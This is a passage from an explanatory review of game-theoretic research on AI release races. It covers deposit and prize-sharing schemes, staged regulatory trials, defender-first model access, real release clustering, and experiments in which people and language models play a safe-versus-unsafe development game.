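A disaster on the scale considered in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* might leave no court to award damages. Tan therefore proposes that a company deposit money through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before it deploys artificial general intelligence. Only the leader can lose the deposit, so it does not cancel out the way the shared loss from a disaster does.

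In the earlier example, where a disaster cost each player 100, a player preferred leading to following at any value above 10. Deployment benefits the two players together only at values above 60. According to Tan's formula, raising the threshold from 10 to 60 requires a deposit of 200, twice one player's loss. A deposit of 50 would raise it only to 22.5.

Tan says the full deposit eliminates the "suicide region", but this is true only for the players' combined payoff. At a value of 70, the leader still expects to lose 12, and it deploys because it would lose 20 by following.

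The formula also assumes that a company loses its deposit only if the system proves unsafe. But in Tan's description, a company that deploys without an independent safety certificate loses the deposit whatever happens next. A guaranteed loss deters more than a possible one, so a deposit of 40 would be enough in the example. Still, Tan accepts that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and sees the scheme as more practical for disasters that society would survive.

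Prize-sharing reduces the reward for going first. If the follower receives a share S of the value, the threshold reaches the joint optimum when

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

where, as before, π is the chance that the system is safe, D each player's loss and I the cost of deployment. In the example, S is 42%. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, it rises to 49%. At 50%, leading is always worse than following by the cost of deployment, so each player would prefer the other to go first, even with a system that would benefit both.

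Tan suggests a windfall clause, a commitment to give away part of any extreme profits. The clause has a larger effect if the money goes to the rival, because that makes both leading less attractive and following more attractive. A clause that paid the general public would have to take 83% of the prize to have the same effect as one that gave 42% to the rival.

### Approval in two stages

Taxes and liability work less well if the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk. Suppose a model might cause harm worth 10, and the regulator thinks the chance is 10% but the developer thinks it is 2%. If the developer must pay for any harm, it expects to pay 0.2, although the regulator expects harm of 1. The regulator could multiply the charge by five, but only if it knew what the developer believed.

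Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a rule that does not require this knowledge. The regulator first either allows a general release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the model widely or must withdraw it. They show that this rule achieves the best outcome for society in their model. The rule resembles the "sandboxes" in which more than 50 financial regulators let firms try out new products on a few customers.

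A larger trial is more likely to reveal a problem but exposes more people to it. In their formula, the chance of learning something is (users / κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees a result and α is less than 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a trial with 2,500 users has a 50% chance of revealing something.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023), an earlier version of the work, found that neither regulatory approval nor liability was sufficient by itself. Mandatory testing combined with liability achieved the best outcome when tests were cheap, even if developers could pay only limited damages.

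The 2026 model has a single developer, so it does not show how the rule would affect a race. In the two-period game of Choi and colleagues, a compulsory trial period would force both companies to wait. With perfect tests, this would raise each company's payoff from 0.26 to 0.36. If tests found only 80% of faults, it would lower the payoff to 0.22. The delay might still be better for society if an unsafe model could do enough harm.

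### Giving defenders access first

Some capabilities help both attackers and defenders, so whether a release is safe depends partly on who gets the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* studies this problem for models that can find software security flaws. A laboratory chooses how many weekly rounds, up to 48, to withhold its new model from attackers while defenders use it. It can also withhold the model from both sides.

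A defender and an attacker then compete over up to three flaws. The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users take nine more weeks to install it. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, or work out the exploit from a patch the defender has shipped. In each round, both choose one action at the same time, and the quality of their AI model determines their chance of success.

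Each possible situation in a round is a small zero-sum game with a single value, so backward induction gives a unique result. The laboratory then compares the results for every possible head start, subtracting a penalty for each week of delay.

The case study is Anthropic's move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. The paper's estimated success rates imply the following average times for a single flaw, with each side working independently:

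| | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Both use Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender uses Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

A head start for defenders therefore reverses the order in which they finish. With two flaws, the best head start is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under a general release to 0.27. Across four successive changes of model, giving defenders access first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied the success rates.

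The length of the head start is much less certain than its benefit. With one flaw instead of two, the best length is 12 weeks. The success rates come from a panel of AI-simulated experts who converted benchmark results into weekly probabilities. The cost of delay is an assumption, and a higher cost shortens the head start.

The paper leaves competition between laboratories for future work. If a rival released an equally capable model to everyone in week 6, attackers could use that model, and the remaining 18 weeks of the first laboratory's limited release would protect nobody. The first laboratory would also have lost the chance to reach the general market first. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* sketches an argument that companies shorten such limited releases as the first-mover advantage grows. A common date for general release would remove this pressure if every laboratory with a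 comparable model observed it.

Anthropic took this approach with Project Glasswing, its programme for Mythos Preview, though no law required it to. Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the public release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the programme as an example of a voluntary limited trial.

### Rules and commitments in late 2026

China's rules come closest, among existing ones, to removing moves from the game tree. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* explains that since August 2023, companies there have had to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before deploying generative AI services. A company therefore cannot choose "release" until it has approval. The preprint treats this requirement as a waiting period, but it is also a minimum standard because the review can reject a model.

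The EU's AI Act also removes the option to release high-risk systems that have not passed their assessment. For the largest general-purpose models, it requires adversarial testing and incident reports, which add to the cost of a release and reveal more about its risks. Choi and colleagues note that the European Commission has proposed postponing parts of the Act until 2027.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires companies to disclose information but not to test quality. It changes what rivals and the public can see, which could slow a race or speed it up. Tan expects reliable monitoring to slow a race while rivals are far from deployment, because a leader that knows they are far away can wait. Near the end of the race, a company could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and deploy an unsafe system as a result.

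In the United States, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as an invitation for the companies to press ahead and police themselves. The accord doesn't restrict release dates or make companies pay for harm. It changes what a company's board and auditors know before a launch, which affects timing only if one of them is willing to stop the launch. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. A binding accord would penalize companies for skipping an audit, but it would remove the option of an early release only if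 a company had to pass the audit before launching.

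## Do real releases and experiments behave as the games predict?

In November 2025, four leading AI companies released models within eight days.

| Date | Company | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November | xAI | Grok 4.1 |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 19 November | OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model |
| 24 November | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 |

The date for Grok 4.1 comes from xAI's launch post, which TestingCatalog (2025) quotes. TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) gives the other three dates.

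A single model can have several release dates. From 1 to 14 November, xAI gave early versions of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users without announcing it, and tested how often they preferred the new model to the old one. It launched the model publicly on 17 November, but VentureBeat (2025) reports that developers could not build on it until 19 November. Google's release came on 18 November, so xAI was more than two weeks ahead, one day ahead or one day behind, depending on which date counts. In the game tree, the silent rollout is a limited release that rivals may not notice.

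It is also unclear who won. TechTalks counts three changes of leader in that week, but Anthropic claimed first place only for coding, agents and computer use. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* ranks the model second at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks, one point behind the Google model released six days earlier.

Similar coincidences followed in 2026, such as on 5 February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Two other launches look less like a race to be first, because they offered a level of ability that customers could already buy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Elon Musk presented Grok 4.5, released on 8 July, as comparable to Anthropic's Opus models but faster and cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes a model with nearly the intelligence of the company's Claude Fable 5 at half the price.

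### Preemption, shared causes or chance

If four companies each launched five models a year at random times, all four would launch within eight days of each other about once in 65 years. With 12 launches a year each, this would happen about once every two and a half years. The November cluster is therefore remarkable only if minor launches don't count, but it includes a specialised coding model. That week is also a poor test because people noticed it for being unusual.

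*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that models in the top quarter for capability are released at an average rate of 0.54 a week, but only 24% of weeks have at least one such release. If the releases were independent, 42% of weeks would have one. So releases cluster, although one company launching several versions of a model on the same day would produce the same pattern.

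The same data include 30 models that were near the frontier when they came out, eight of them from Anthropic. The median Anthropic release came one week after a rival's. If the other 22 releases had been spread randomly over the 116 weeks of data, the median gap would have been nearly four weeks. But eight releases is a small sample, and chance alone would produce a gap this short about 3% to 22% of the time, depending on how the dates round to whole weeks.

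Even if chance is not the explanation, companies may release together because something else affects them all. Each explanation predicts something different:

- **Hardware cycles:** releases should follow the arrival of new chips by a similar interval, including at companies that barely compete with each other. Google trains Gemini on chips of its own design, so a shared supply of Nvidia chips would not easily explain its place in the November cluster.
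- **Conferences and holidays:** clusters should fall in the same weeks each year.
- **Preemption:** a company should bring its planned date forward when it learns of a rival's plans, and release a less finished model as a result.

Public release dates cannot confirm preemption because they don't show when a company had planned to release, but they can rule out some reactions. xAI began its silent rollout 17 days before Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, so Google's launch cannot have prompted the rollout, though xAI may have expected the launch. OpenAI released its coding model one day after Google's launch. It could have chosen that date in response, but it could not have built the model in a day.

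Being a few days ahead also seems to gain a company little. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that only about 12% of developers on OpenRouter reconsider their choice of model in any week, so a company with a one-week lead would reach few of them before its rival arrived. An established model loses about 23% of its revenue share in the four weeks after a comparable rival's release, and 21% in four-week periods without such a release. That comparison is weak because periods without such a release are rare and mostly involve models far from the frontier.

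These figures fit the version of the two-company race in which a head start must last to be worth something and both companies release together. They are harder to reconcile with the version in which the first company always keeps 70% of its model's value and the follower waits about two years. But consumers may behave differently from developers, and companies may also launch models to impress investors or future employees.

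### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies have published part of their strategy. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

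This clause applies at information sets that follow a rival's release. OpenAI can see the release but may not know whether the rival's safeguards are adequate, so the same information set contains histories in which they are and histories in which they are not. OpenAI can distinguish these histories by checking the safeguards before it responds.

OpenAI's clause resembles the strategy of copying a rival's move, which led both companies to wait in the two-period game with visible moves. It is a weaker deterrent because OpenAI says only that it may relax its safeguards, and a rival might not mind if it did.

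According to Time magazine, Anthropic promised in its policy of February 2026 to delay development if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic can't easily tell whether it is ahead, because a rival's strongest model may be unreleased. Its information set therefore includes histories in which it leads and others in which it does not. If two companies had the same policy and each thought it was probably behind, neither would delay, although one of them would be ahead unless they were level.

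The evidence that competition affects testing is more direct. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests linked the change to pressure to release quickly. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Preemption predicts shorter tests, but better tools could also shorten them.

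### Releasing again and again

In the general tree, each company releases once, but real companies replace their models often. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 in well under a year, with at least two versions in between.

The monthly game in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* allows for this. Its two developers are identical, and research advances at a fixed speed that neither controls. A strategy depends only on how far each developer's current model lags behind the frontier. For example, a developer might release when its own model is three months behind and its rival's is up to date.

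The game's demand formula comes from the OpenRouter data. A model's share of customers is proportional to e^(2.74k), where k is its capability in standard deviations, and the frontier advances by 1.06 standard deviations a year. A model that is one month more advanced than its rival therefore attracts about 27% more customers, and one that is six months more advanced attracts about four times as many.

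To see why developers don't release every small improvement, suppose that rivals' models stay the same. Let G(Δ) be the extra yearly profit from releasing a model that is better than the current one by Δ. If a developer's research advances at speed g, the discount rate is r and a release costs F, the developer should release when

g × G′(Δ) = r × (G(Δ) − rF).

The left side is how fast the gain from a release grows while the developer waits. The right side is the loss from postponing that gain, minus the interest saved by paying for the release later. A higher release cost increases the interest saved by waiting, so releases become less frequent and each one is a bigger improvement.

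Competition gives developers another reason to take turns. If three developers each have 27% of the market and other models have the rest, a developer that moves ahead by 0.3 standard deviations, or about three and a half months of progress, raises its share to 46%. One that falls behind by the same amount drops to 14%. A developer gains more share by moving ahead than it loses by falling behind, so developers prefer to leapfrog each other instead of keeping level, which is why the monthly game has no ties.

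The table gives the number of releases per developer per year. The cartel maximises the developers' joint profit, and the planner also counts the benefit to customers.

| Cost of a release, as a share of the developers' combined annual revenue | Competing developers | Cartel | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4 |

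Leading developers release about four to six times a year, as the game predicts when release costs are low. This is limited support for the game, because plausible release costs range from a few tenths of a percent to a few percent of revenue, and the predicted frequency varies widely over that range. For some costs in the range, the game has no equilibrium unless developers randomise.

Other predictions fit less well. At low costs, each developer should release a month or two after its rival, but Anthropic's median frontier release came one week after a rival's. The lead in capability should change 8 to 12 times a year, whereas the lead in revenue on OpenRouter changed 11 times in 116 weeks, and Anthropic held it in 106 of them. Such a persistent lead suggests that the assumption of two identical developers leaves out something important, although revenue is not the same as capability.

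The cartel releases less often than competitors because it gains nothing when one member takes customers from the other. The planner also ignores such transfers, but it counts the benefits that customers receive without paying for them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that when a developer improves its model, the profit it takes from rivals equals 74% of this unpaid benefit. Competing developers therefore release less often than the planner would. This remains true when the paper gives customers' benefits a lower weight. For instance, at a cost of 0.6%, the planner releases six times a year and competitors release four times.

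This seems to contradict the games in which competition makes companies release too early, but the planner in this model does not count harm from unsafe models. Safety work appears only as part of the cost of a release, and waiting does not make a model safer but only leaves customers with an older one. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, by contrast, a model does less harm the longer its company works on it, so society gains from delay.

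The table also shows how much harm would change the result. Suppose every release does the same amount of damage to people outside the market. A planner would treat this damage as an extra release cost. If a release costs the developer 0.6% of annual revenue and does damage worth another 3.4%, the planner faces a total cost of 4% and releases four times a year, as often as the competing developers. With much greater damage, competitors would release too often. For two developers with a combined revenue of $20 billion, 3.4% is $680 million per release. Most releases probably do less harm, but a single catastrophe could do far more.

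### A race between people

Experiments with volunteers can repeat the same race under different rules, which is impossible with real companies. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment and 338 were included in the main analysis. The experiment tests the choice between safe and unsafe development, not the choice of release dates.

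Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company, in the race that *Humans Are More Diverse* later reused. Unsafe development moves a company 1.5 steps per round instead of 1, and the race lasts nine rounds on average. In every round, both players chose at the same time and then saw each other's choices.

Unsafe development also paid more in each round. A player who chose it against a safe rival earned 2.4, while the rival earned 0.6. If both chose unsafe development, each earned 2, and if both chose safe development, each earned 1. The player who had gone further by the end won a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied players split it.

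Only winners, including players who tied, risked a setback, which would cost them everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk, p, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. Different groups played with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

If each player either always plays safe or always plays unsafe, the average payoffs to the player in the row are:

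| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

A player whose rival is safe does better by staying safe when 59 > 121.6 × (1 − p), which means p must be above 0.515. A player whose rival is unsafe does better by switching to safe only when p is above 0.921. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to be unsafe when p is below 0.515, and for both to be safe when p is above 0.921. Between these thresholds both outcomes are equilibria, so the players face a coordination problem.

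These thresholds no longer hold if players can respond to each other. Suppose a player chooses unsafe development once and then copies the rival's previous move. Against a rival who always plays safe, this player stays half a step ahead and wins. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, the winner's risk is 10%, so the player earns about 99 on average, compared with 59 from always playing safe. When such strategies are possible, always playing safe is therefore never an equilibrium in the experiment.

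Fernández Domingos and Han compare four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival after the first move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. At a maximum risk of 10% or 60%, the only equilibria are to always play unsafe or to start unsafe and then copy. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy. Two players who do this stay safe throughout, because each would copy an unsafe move by the other.

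The results differ sharply from this prediction. The middle column below comes from an evolutionary model in which players tend to adopt strategies that earn more, with Fernández Domingos and Han's reference settings. The last column covers decisions from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
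| 90% | 2% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypothesis that people would play safer at 90% than at 60%, but there was no difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour. People did choose unsafe development more often at 10%, but that group was added after the first results came in.

The evolutionary model can match the observed pattern only with a lot of noise. At its best-fitting setting, a player comparing two strategies would adopt the better one just 62% of the time, even if it earned 50 more (half the prize). Payoffs mattered less to the participants than the equilibrium analysis assumes.

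The rival's last move mattered more. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so, in a regression that also accounted for each player's first move and position in the race. This exploratory finding does not prove that one choice caused the next, but it fits strategies that copy a rival.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had been safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%. This effect was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the regression left out the player's first move. For players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again.

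The stakes were also small, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. An AI company deciding whether to cut corners has far more at risk and more time to think, and its mistakes can harm its rivals and the public.

### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, seven language models each played the same game against copies of themselves. Five of the seven were small or inexpensive versions, although the paper's subtitle refers to frontier models. The table shows results from the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels.

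| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The models responded to risk differently, which the averages don't show. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average of 33% implies that it mostly chose safe development at the middle level too. This is close to the equilibrium analysis for players who never change their move, in which mutual safety becomes possible once the maximum risk passes 51.5%. GPT-5-nano hardly responded to the risk. Gemini 3 Flash did respond, but it still chose unsafe development 54% of the time when the maximum risk was 90%.

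The rival's previous move best predicted an unsafe choice by people and by Claude Sonnet 5, while the distance between the players best predicted one by GPT-5-nano. People's play also varied much more than any single model's. An algorithm that grouped similar races found 11 patterns of play. All 11 occurred among the human participants, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three.

Some of the models may not have understood the game. The main comprehension test covered only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Small changes to the prompt also affected the models' choices. Among the models tested with different personalities, telling them to be very tolerant of risk instead of very cautious raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage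 points. The rates of unsafe choices therefore describe how the models respond to a particular prompt, and cannot show how they would advise a company about a real release.

The paper also extends the game to three, four and five companies. If k of N companies choose safe development in a round, each safe company earns 4/D − 1 and each unsafe one earns 6/D, where D = k + 1.5(N − k). The prize stays at 100, and companies that tie for first place share it.

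For companies that never change their move, these payoffs make safety harder to sustain as the number of companies grows. Each company's share of the prize shrinks if all stay safe, while a company that alone chooses the unsafe move can still win all of it. The second column below gives the lowest maximum risk at which no company would gain by doing so. The last two columns show how often the two small OpenAI models that played this version chose the unsafe move.

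| Companies | Risk needed for all to stay safe | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 78% | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 83% | 22% | 84% |

With three or more companies, it is also an equilibrium for every company to play unsafe at any level of risk, because a company that plays safe alone earns nothing or loses money. But neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew.

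The largest change came between two companies and three, when GPT-5.4-nano's rate of unsafe development rose from about 55% to 84%. The rate rose by 26 to 35 percentage points at all three risk levels, even at 10%, where the equilibrium for unchanging players is unsafe with either two or three companies. The thresholds therefore don't explain the increase. The two-player races were not run under matched conditions, and adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. With only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, the experiment cannot separate the effect of an extra rival from these other changes.
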